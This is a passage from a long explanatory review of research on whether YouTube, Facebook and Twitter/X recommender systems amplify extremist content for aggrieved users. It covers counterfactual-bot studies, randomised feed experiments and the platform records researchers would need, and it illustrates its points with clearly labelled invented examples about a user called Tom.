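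In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were no more common near the end than near the beginning, and longer sessions did not contain a larger share of them. This is good evidence against the idea that viewers drift from news to far-right videos in a single sitting. It is much weaker evidence against slow change, because 80% of sessions contained only one video. Someone who watched one recommended video every evening for a year could gradually move toward far-right videos without any session showing a trend.

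Over the four years, about 0.05% of users in a given month watched mainly far-right channels, and this group shrank slightly after peaking in late 2016. Yet far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, so a stable number of people were watching more. After people watched four or more far-right videos in one session, their daily viewing of such videos rose by about 31 seconds more than that of similar people who had not. The researchers warn against concluding that these sessions caused the increase, since people whose interest is growing will watch several in a row anyway.

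People in the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people bring their tastes to YouTube. We would equally expect this pattern if some of them had acquired the taste on YouTube and then looked for more elsewhere. The researchers also say they can conclude little about individuals or small groups from their analysis, and aggrieved users receptive to extremism may be a small group.

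### Counterfactual bots

Browsing records show what people watched but not what they would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to find out by giving automated accounts the histories of real people. The method works like this:

1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos that a real person watched. Their histories came from a Nielsen desktop panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.
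2. Four new accounts each watch the first 60 of these videos, so YouTube has the same information about all four.
3. One account, the control, goes on to watch the 60 videos that the person really watched next.
4. The other three choose only from recommendations. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the home page.
5. The researchers give every video the partisan score of its channel and subtract each of these three accounts' scores from the control's.

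If the control's videos are further to the right than those of an account that only follows recommendations, the person was choosing more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended on its own. If the recommendation-only account moves further right than the control, the algorithm is recommending more extreme videos than the person chose.

The experiment ran in early 2023 and used 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right videos. For centrist histories, the accounts hardly differed. For far-right histories, the recommendation-only accounts watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Choosing from the home page led to the most moderate viewing. The same held after a burst of far-right videos, when any overreaction by the recommender to recent behaviour would have been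 most likely to appear.

In a related experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos. A few still appeared on the home page after 90, and they faded more slowly for accounts that had started with 120 far-right videos. YouTube's recommendations therefore respond to changes in what a user watches, which is one half of a feedback loop. In this experiment, that response reduced far-right recommendations.

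This is the strongest evidence that YouTube in 2023 did not drag people rightward against their inclinations. But the comparison is between a person who uses recommendations selectively and an account that obeys them. Neither is a person without recommendations. Here is how that could matter for Tom, with invented figures:

| Who is watching | Far-right videos out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Tom, choosing freely, with recommendations available | 30 |
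| An account that always plays the top recommendation | 15 |
| Tom on a version of YouTube without recommendations | 20 |

The researchers would observe the first two rows and conclude, correctly, that relying entirely on recommendations would halve Tom's far-right viewing. They could not observe the third row. In this example, recommendations raise his viewing from 20 far-right videos to 30 because he picks the most extreme item from each list. If the researchers subtracted one account's score from the other's, they would attribute those ten extra videos to his preferences.

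The experiment has two less important limits that also affect what it can show about extremism. "Far right" meant a score at least two standard deviations to the right of the average channel, and a channel can reach that score without promoting hatred or violence. The accounts also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, so the experiment can't rule out that YouTube responds differently to a habit built up slowly.

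### Recommendations on volunteers' own accounts

A replayed history of 60 videos is still short compared with the years of activity on a real account. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, therefore asked 1,639 American volunteers to log in to their own accounts in autumn 2020. Each started from one of 24 randomly assigned videos and followed a series of recommendations while a browser plug-in recorded what YouTube offered. Some volunteers clicked on whatever interested them most, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

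Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people did when they could choose, but not when they followed the fixed rules. The politics of the video on the screen strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations. Videos watched before the last two had little influence.

This fits the sidebar results from the counterfactual bots, where recommendations soon came to reflect new viewing patterns instead of old ones. It suggests that a resentful user and a contented user who open the same video will see much the same list beside it. Tom's grievance would affect his recommendations mainly through the videos he chooses to open, each of which would lead to recommendations of similar videos.

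Brown and colleagues found that as people kept clicking, the recommendations covered a narrower range of opinion and moved toward moderately conservative videos, whatever the person's party. That would shift a far-right viewer's recommendations toward the centre and a left-wing viewer's to the right. The study found no general movement toward more extreme material on either side. However, each volunteer took part in only one session, and the study measured ideology rather than extremism or grievance.

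Brown and colleagues first posted their results in May 2022, and the journal *Political Communication* published them in 2026. The results describe YouTube as it was almost six years before publication in the journal.

### Do creators lead their viewers?

None of these studies examines how creators respond to their audiences. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025) compared a year of Americans' viewing with the videos that channels published over the same period. The study also surveyed 1,100 people in August 2021 and again in August 2022, asking, for example, whether they would support an organisation that sometimes used violence on behalf of their views about abortion.

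The study labelled people "more extreme" if their score on any issue they were asked about had risen by over one standard deviation more than the average. Of the 158 people who qualified, only 52 had watched enough YouTube to analyse. The comparison group was 286 people whose views had changed little. The label is weak because, if changes in score followed a bell curve, about 16% of people would qualify whatever caused the changes, including careless answers. In the study, 14.4% qualified.

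The videos that the "more extreme" group watched contained 13% more language of grievance and 7% more anger, as measured by software that counts words associated with particular emotions. But both fell in that group's viewing over the year, whereas an escalating feedback loop would have raised them. The channels this group favoured published videos with 40% more anger than other channels. Most of the favoured channels were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, so the finding is about angry news coverage, not extremist content.

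The researchers used Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series, such as the anger in newly published videos, improve predictions of another, such as the anger in the videos people watch, beyond what the second series' own past allows. In the "more extreme" group, anger in new videos predicted anger in viewing within three days, and the reverse was also true. We would expect this result if creators and audiences were making each other angrier, or if news from Ukraine made both of them angry at slightly different times. The researchers say that the tests don't establish causes.

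They ran these tests on six kinds of language, in two directions, for two groups of people. Six of the 24 results were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But for each result they reported the time lag that gave the strongest evidence, which makes false positives more likely. The study didn't record recommendations, so it can't show whether YouTube's ranking rewarded the angrier videos.

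### Facebook's 64%

The best-known figure on the other side comes from inside Facebook. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. She reported that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups, mostly through the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

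The 64% is therefore a share of joins to extremist groups, not of all group joins or of people, so one person who joins 20 extremist groups counts 20 times. The Journal's account doesn't include the number of joins, the period they cover or the test for calling a group extremist. It is also unclear from the account whether the figure is for Germany alone, although other employees told the paper that the problem was not unique to Germany.

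The 64% figure also lacks a comparison with other groups, so it doesn't show whether extremist groups depended unusually heavily on these tools. If the same tools produced 40% of joins to gardening groups, for example, extremist groups depended on them more than gardening groups did, but at 80% they depended on them less.

Even with a comparison, the share of joins that came through a recommendation tool does not measure how many joins the tool caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The click is attributed to the recommendation, but a shopper who needed a hat might have searched for one anyway.

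Suppose Facebook recorded 100 joins to extremist groups, 64 of them through recommendations, and 30 of those 64 people would otherwise have found the same group by searching or through a friend. Recommendations then caused 34 joins. But 64 could also be too low a count, because someone who joins through a recommendation may invite other people, whose joins would be recorded as coming from invitations. A few members can send many invitations. Kornbluh (2021) cited a later internal Facebook report on Stop the Steal, the movement that rejected Donald Trump's election defeat in 2020, in which 0.3% of group members were responsible for 30% of invitations.

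Despite its gaps, the figure should count as some evidence. Facebook's researcher had access to records that outsiders lacked, and she concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". At least some of those people probably wouldn't have found the group without a recommendation.

The 64% is also compatible with the findings from YouTube. Joining a Facebook group is much like subscribing to a YouTube channel, because both bring a steady supply of new posts. Facebook measured how people came to join groups in 2016, while Chen and colleagues measured what people watched in 2020, when most of the subscriptions already existed. On either platform, recommendations could have been important in getting people to join or subscribe but minor in what they viewed afterwards.

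Facebook told the Journal that it was "not the same company today". It later announced that it would stop recommending political groups with these tools, according to Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*.

### YouTube's change in 2019

YouTube had changed its recommendation system by then. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, videos that come close to breaking its rules. In June it said that the time people spent watching such videos and harmful misinformation because of recommendations had fallen by 50%. In December it put the fall at 70%, this time counting only recommended videos from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

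That last condition matters for people like Tom. Suppose that subscribers, the most committed viewers, accounted for half of the borderline viewing that came from recommendations, and that the change didn't affect them. A 70% fall among everyone else would then be a 35% fall overall.

Chen and colleagues wrote that nobody had independently checked YouTube's figures against people's behaviour. They cite simulations, run by Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid during and after 2019, that give some outside support for the direction of the change. Problematic videos became less common among the recommendations in these simulations, though viewers could still reach them.

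Most of the records described here begin after the change. The extension data and the volunteers' sessions date from 2020, the production study from 2021 and 2022, and the counterfactual bots from 2023. Researchers can replay an old viewing history only on the current YouTube, because the 2017 system no longer exists. The Nielsen records from 2016 to 2019 cover the earlier period, but they don't include the recommendations people saw.

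A finding that YouTube seldom led non-subscribers to extremist channels in 2020 therefore can't show that Tufekci was wrong in 2018. YouTube's own figures slightly support her claim, because its recommendations must have been producing a good deal of this viewing for the company to cut it by more than half. YouTube hasn't disclosed how much of the viewing was of extremist content or how much was by aggrieved users.

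### What browsing records leave out

An ordinary browsing history lists the pages that a person opened. If Tom clicked on one extremist video, his history looks the same whether YouTube showed him 50 such videos or only that one. Chen and colleagues and Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the recommendations. The Nielsen panels and the production study could not, so they measure consumption, while the second link of the claim is about exposure.

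The lack of phone data is a larger gap. Browser extensions and desktop panels don't record what happens inside an app. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 40% of a mobile panel visited YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20% of a desktop panel. People who watch on a phone late at night may choose different videos from people at a desk. Most use of TikTok and Instagram takes place in apps, so we can learn very little from desktop records about the feeds where audits have recently found the most hateful material.

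Data donated by users can help, depending on what they contain. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) uses lists of followed public pages and groups donated by 1,115 Americans, along with 193 million posts that a sample of those pages and groups published between 2012 and 2023. The posts provide a long record of what people could have seen, but the donated lists can't show which posts reached anyone's feed. Followed sources also supplied only 30–40% of what Facebook showed people in 2021 and 2022.

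A browsing history doesn't include the feed a person would have had under a different system, but researchers can sometimes capture that feed too. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a dataset from February 2023 of the recommended and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 Americans, collected at the same time. In a politically balanced subset of 376 people, Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the recommended feeds of 179. The recommender also made right-leaning accounts in general more visible, apparently because they posted more agitating material and received more attention from Musk.

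With paired feeds like these, researchers could calculate amplification for each person and compare aggrieved users with everyone else. But the participants used the recommender throughout, and it had already influenced whom they followed and what they clicked. Researchers would have had to switch them to the chronological feed for a month to learn how they would have behaved on it.

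## What have experiments on people's feeds found?

In an experiment on people's feeds, researchers randomly assign some people to get the recommender and others to get something else. This separates the recommender's effect from the user's taste, which browsing records alone can't do.

Suppose 1,000 people use a platform that offers a recommended feed and a chronological one, and 100 of them are keen on extremist posts. Such posts make up 10% of what those 100 see on either feed, and the other 900 see none. The choice of feed therefore doesn't change how much extremist content anyone sees, but the 100 keen users happen to prefer the recommended feed.

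| | Keen users | Other users | Average extremist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended feed | 80 | 360 | 1.8% |
| Chose the chronological feed | 20 | 540 | 0.4% |
| Assigned to the recommended feed | 50 | 450 | 1% |
| Assigned to the chronological feed | 50 | 450 | 1% |

When people choose their own feed, those on the recommended feed see about five times as much extremist content, even though the feed has no effect. Random assignment splits the users who are keen on such content roughly equally between the feeds, and the difference disappears.

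Random assignment also balances everything else that people bring to the experiment, including their grievances and any accounts that earlier recommendations led them to follow. An experiment therefore can't measure any effects the old feed had before the change, only what the change does from the day it begins.

### Twitter's holdout

Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms run large experiments all the time but rarely disclose them. Twitter published results from one. When it introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological timeline for comparison. Such a group is called a holdout.

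*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. The paper identified 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries and counted how many people in each group saw those legislators' posts between 1 April and 15 August 2020.

In six of the seven countries, the ranked timeline amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. On the scale used here, where 1 means no difference, amplification in Canada was 2.67 for the Conservatives and 1.43 for the Liberals. These ratios count people reached, not shares of impressions. They may be so high partly because the ranked timeline also showed posts from accounts that users didn't follow.

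Contrary to the popular claim, the ranked timeline generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany, less than moderate parties in the same country. But a far-right legislator's post may not contain anything extremist, and most people who post extremist content are not legislators. The researchers also had no information about users' grievances.

Nobody in the holdout had ever had a ranked home timeline, because Twitter assigned existing accounts to the holdout when it introduced ranking and new accounts when people created them. Few later experiments have had this advantage. But the holdout was not fully separated from Twitter's algorithms, because Twitter still suggested accounts to follow and people saw posts that others had found through the ranked timeline and shared. Huszár and colleagues think this spillover made their estimates too low.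 Their study measured what people saw and did not test whether it changed their beliefs.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta also studied beliefs. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting US users chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than users who kept the normal feed. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content and fewer slurs on Facebook. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's recommender therefore reduced content from untrustworthy sources but increased uncivil content.

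The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. Researchers removed all reshared posts from a random group's feeds for three months and again detected no effect on opinions.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the recommender running but changed what it favoured. They studied 23,377 US users over the same three months. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. These users were more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

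The researchers found no significant effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation (liking one's own party's supporters more than the other party's). They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

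This is good evidence that like-minded posts on Facebook were not driving most users' political attitudes during those months. It is much weaker evidence about extremist content, because the experiment barely changed how much of it people saw. The closest measure was posts containing slurs, which fell from 0.034% of views to 0.030%. At these users' daily viewing rate, that is a change from one such post every 11 days to one every 13. Even if each of these posts had a powerful effect, removing so few would hardly show up in a survey.

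### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Around the 2020 election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although it was their control group's feed that changed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers might therefore misjudge how Facebook's recommender normally behaves.

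Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a separate set of Facebook data on links to news sites, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the difference.

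To estimate roughly how much the emergency changes could matter, suppose that untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed and therefore 5.9% of the algorithmic one. If the changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, the ordinary recommender would have shown 7.8% (5.9 ÷ 0.76). Amplification would then be 0.78 instead of 0.59, so the recommender would still have shown less of this content than the chronological feed did.

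This calculation could be wrong in either direction. It applies the whole drop to all three months, although the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. But if false claims surged after the election, the emergency changes may have cut exposure by more than 24%.

The journal *Science* published the criticism in 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original authors, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The original paper warned that the results might have been different if something other than a chronological feed had replaced the usual recommender, but that warning doesn't cover a change to the usual recommender itself.

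The dispute also affects the findings on attitudes. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with a recommender that Facebook had made safer than usual, so their experiment can't show how a chronological feed compares with the ordinary recommender. This criticism applies less to the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed and the emergency changes presumably applied to both.

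### What people engage with and what they say they want

Twitter's recommender may have favoured hostile posts while showing people higher-quality news. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a three-week experiment in which researchers used a browser tool to randomly restrict people to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable.

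*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked at every kind of post. In February 2023, the researchers collected two Twitter feeds from each of 806 Americans. Each person rated the first ten posts from both feeds, mixed in random order. The study therefore compared two feeds for the same person, without assigning anybody to a feed.

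| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's or another political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political posts | −0.18 |

People preferred the political posts in the chronological feed to the ones the recommender chose, so the recommender does not simply give people what they want. Someone like Tom might reply to every hostile post he sees and still say he would rather not see them.

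The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked the same posts, about 20 per person, by what the person said they wanted. This feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. If aggrieved users behave in the same way, ranking posts by what they say they want could remove those that insult them and keep those that blame someone else. That is a guess, because the study measured hostility between political camps, not extremist content or grievance. It also recorded reactions to single posts, and those reactions may not last.

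### Turning X's recommender on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found lasting effects on opinion, but only in one direction. In July 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

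Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, one on each group, comparing users who switched feeds with those who stayed. The table gives the effects of switching in standard deviations.

| Change of feed | Engagement with X | Conservative views on policy and current events | Following conservative accounts |
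|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to algorithmic | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Algorithmic to chronological | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

All three effects of turning the recommender on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching also made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither change of feed affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation.

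The likely explanation is that the recommender showed people accounts that they then followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. When other users switched it off, they kept following the same accounts, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

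Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the groups' *chronological* feeds after the seven weeks, and found that the recommender had changed what people would see without it. Conservative accounts supplied about 15% of the posts in that feed for people who had stayed on it throughout, and about 24% for those who had switched to the algorithmic feed.

This also changes what a measurement of amplification means. Suppose conservative posts make up 30% of the algorithmic feed. Amplification is 2 compared with the original chronological feed, but only 1.25 compared with the chronological feed seven weeks later, even though the algorithmic feed still has the same share of conservative posts.

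The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of people. Random assignment makes each row of the table a fair comparison, but the two rows describe different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may also have differed in unmeasured ways that made them easier to influence. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The experiment also doesn't prove that the newly followed accounts changed people's opinions, because the recommender changed both the accounts people followed and their opinions at the same time.

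None of this is evidence of radicalisation. Conservative views on inflation or Ukraine are not extremism, and the researchers did not measure extremist content. They did ask respondents whether the investigations into Trump were an attack on people like them, which is close to measuring a grievance. But they measured this outcome after the exposure, so it bears on whether a recommender can create grievances, not on how it treats people who already have them.

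### What switching off can't reveal

If the asymmetry is real, an experiment that only switches ranking off can find no effect even when the recommender has had a large one. Suppose Tom's hostility to immigrants was 50 on a 100-point scale when he joined a platform. Recommendations led him to follow several anti-immigrant accounts, and his score rose to 60. Researchers then move half of a large group of people like him to a chronological feed. These people still follow the accounts, so the average stays at 60 in both halves, and the researchers report no effect. Their result is correct for what happens when such people stop using the recommender, but it doesn't include the ten points the recommender added before the experiment.

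This could explain the findings of Guess and colleagues, since their participants kept their friends, pages and groups. Solomon Messing of New York University noted in a letter to *Science* about the 2020 project that Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, and that these recommendations may polarise the networks people form.

That explanation is weaker for the results of Nyhan and colleagues, who demoted posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. They also found no sign that the effect depended on how many years a person had been on Facebook. But participants still got more than a third of their posts from like-minded sources, and opinions may persist after the posts that formed them have gone. The researchers also warn that showing people less like-minded content might lower polarisation by less than showing them more would raise it. They chose to reduce it for ethical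 reasons.

Researchers can increase people's exposure more safely in a short experiment on an imitation platform. Liu and colleagues did this in 2025 with simulated YouTube recommendations and found that short-term exposure to a "filter bubble" had only limited effects on polarisation. This is evidence against rapid persuasion by slanted recommendations, but it can't rule out the slower process on X, where people followed new accounts and saw their posts for weeks. The study also measured polarisation, which is not the same as extremism, and its result is not specific to people with a grievance.

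### Reranking hostile posts

Researchers can also re-rank a platform's feed instead of comparing its recommender with no recommender. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility toward the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeing such posts lower in the feed for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points. Affective polarisation here is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one, each rated from 0 to 100.

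Anti-democratic posts are among the closest things to extremist content that these experiments examined, because they can include support for political violence. But many hostile posts about the other party are ordinary partisanship, and the 2.1 points are an average for all participants, not for aggrieved users.

Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 US users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives reordered posts and comments to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about them. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

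On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the warmth scale. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and favouring constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. The other three effects were not statistically significant. The small average effect is compatible with the results of Nyhan and colleagues, who could rule out only much larger effects.

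People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit under the alternatives, but about 20 seconds a day more on X. So a platform doesn't always lose engagement by showing less divisive posts.

Unlike most of these experiments, this one also measured support for violence. Participants said how far they thought their own party was justified in using violence to advance its goals, and whether it was ever acceptable to send threats to the other party's leaders. The alternatives had no significant effect on their answers. This result doesn't support the idea that changing a feed changes extreme beliefs, and it is the most direct evidence here on that question.

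The test was still limited. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phone feeds stayed the same. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The alternatives targeted ordinary political hostility, and most participants may have seen hardly any extremist content to begin with.

### What an average can hide

None of these experiments reported results separately for aggrieved users. The table shows how close the main ones came to measuring what the claim describes.

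| Study | Platform and period | Nearest measure of extremism | Nearest measure of grievance beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, April–August 2020 | Posts by far-left and far-right legislators | None |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, September–December 2020 | Uncivil posts and slurs | None reported |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, September–December 2020 | Slurs; ideological extremity | None |
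| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Hostility toward a political group | None |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, July–September 2023 | None | Life satisfaction |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, September 2024–February 2025 | Support for partisan violence | Well-being and trust in other people |

Unhappy or distrustful people may blame nobody, so the measures in the last column can't identify who is aggrieved.

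An average effect near zero could hide a large effect on aggrieved users. If a feed affects only one group, the average effect is the effect on that group multiplied by the group's share of the sample. For example, if a feed made 2% of users more extreme by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

The same arithmetic shows what a null result does rule out. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, for example, excluded average effects above 0.12 standard deviations.

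| Affected group's share of users | Largest effect on that group still possible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 12 |

If half of all users were susceptible, the experiment would rule out all but a small effect on them. If only 1% were, it would rule out only implausibly large effects, of more than 12 standard deviations. The null results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that recommenders influence everyone, at least for the changes these experiments made, but weak evidence about a small group of aggrieved users.

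But an average effect of about zero is not evidence that the feed makes a few people more extreme. We would see almost the same average if the feed affected nobody, if it made 2% of people much more extreme, or if it made those 2% much less extreme, perhaps because the posts disgusted them.

Effects do differ between groups. In the experiment on X, Republicans and independents seem to account for the change in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers consider the sample too small to test such differences reliably. The result makes it reasonable to look for stronger effects among people who already lean toward a message, but it doesn't show how aggrieved users respond, because party affiliation doesn't measure grievance.

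Searching the data for a group that shows an effect is unreliable. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 estimates for subgroups, defined by characteristics such as ideology, digital literacy and how much political content people had been seeing. If the experiment had no effect on anyone, about 14 of those estimates would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the estimates were significant. They had chosen the subgroups in advance, and grievance was not among the characteristics they used.

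Stray and colleagues also planned in advance to compare people by how much toxic content they saw before the experiment, but have not yet reported the results. An effect concentrated among the heaviest viewers would be the first sign from these experiments that looking only at the average misses something relevant to extremism. Researchers would still need to know which of those viewers had a grievance, since people can see a lot of toxic content because they enjoy political arguments.

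## Which platform records are needed to test the claim?

To compare aggrieved users with everyone else, researchers need survey answers about grievance and the platform's records of what it showed each person. In the EU, vetted researchers can apply for such records, but they must request specific data without knowing what platforms collect, as Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. A vague request for "exposure data" might produce a list of posts that doesn't show how each one reached the user.

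The table lists the records a full test would need. Its numbers refer to the claim's five links: (1) detectable behaviour, (2) amplification, (3) greater amplification for aggrieved users than for others, (4) a feedback loop, and (5) an effect on beliefs or conduct.

| Record | Links | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Every impression, with its time, position and source (feed, search, subscription or outside link) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Counting exposure, and separating what the system chose from what the user looked for |
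| The candidate set, with scores | 2, 3 | Working out what a different feed would have contained |
| Logged propensities | 2, 3, 4 | Estimating how users would have responded to a different ranking |
| The user's responses, including "not interested" | 1, 4 | Finding out what the system could detect, and whether it kept showing posts the user had rejected |
| Model versions and ranking weights | 2, 4 | Telling a change in the software from a change in the user |
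| Experiment assignments | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Comparing people whom the platform randomly gave different feeds |
| Account history from the first day | 1, 2, 4 | Finding out whether recommendations led to the user's subscriptions |
| Removed items and moderation decisions | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Counting extremist posts that people saw before the platform deleted them |

None of these records measures belief, so testing the last link also requires surveys after the exposure.

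*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including individual histories of exposure and engagement, results of tests on new features, and archives of moderated content. The examples don't mention candidate sets or propensities by name. A platform can also object that the requested data don't exist, which may well be true of propensities if its engineers never needed them.

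The records need to include each post's position in the feed, because a user who didn't click on the fortieth post may have disliked it or never scrolled that far. Researchers can correct for bias from a post's position or from the system's choice of posts, but *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) says that methods designed for one of these biases can produce large errors when a log contains both.

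Researchers need the model version because platforms often change their ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that Twitter updated its published weights soon after releasing them in 2023. Two people may also have different versions on the same day. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X released in 2025 and found that its settings can differ between experiment groups. If extremist posts double in Tom's feed in the week he moves to a new group, the cause may be the group's settings rather than his own behaviour.

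### One feed request as a log

Here is an invented log of one feed request. Tom opens his feed at 8 pm, and the software selects three of six candidate posts to show him. A real log would be much longer, since X's 2025 code gathered about 1,700 candidates per request.

| Post | Posted | Does Tom follow the author? | Score | Propensity | Position | Tom's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extremist | 6:10 pm | No | 0.17 | 90% | 1 | Replied |
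| B: factory closures | 6:30 pm | Yes | 0.09 | 80% | 2 | Read for 40 seconds |
| C: extremist | 7:55 pm | Yes | 0.06 | 60% | 3 | None |
| D: football | 7:50 pm | Yes | 0.04 | 40% | Not shown | – |
| E: gardening | 7:20 pm | Yes | 0.02 | 20% | Not shown | – |
| F: celebrity gossip | 7:40 pm | No | 0.01 | 10% | Not shown | – |

Two of the three posts Tom saw were extremist. A chronological feed of the accounts he follows would have shown him posts C, D and E. One of those is extremist, so amplification for this request is 2.

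That figure depends partly on luck, because this system chooses with some randomness. The propensities show what it would do on average if it handled the same request many times. It would show 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 extremist posts out of three, so its average extremist share is 50% and amplification is 1.5. Researchers would then average over many requests and compare aggrieved users with others.

This calculation works only if the candidate set includes every recent post from the accounts Tom follows. If a filter removed some of those posts before the software recorded the set, researchers can't rebuild the chronological feed.

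Tom's account history could change the result again. It might show that he followed C's author in February because the platform suggested the account. Without that suggestion, his chronological feed would have contained D, E and B, none of them extremist. The recommender would then account for both extremist posts he saw, not just one.

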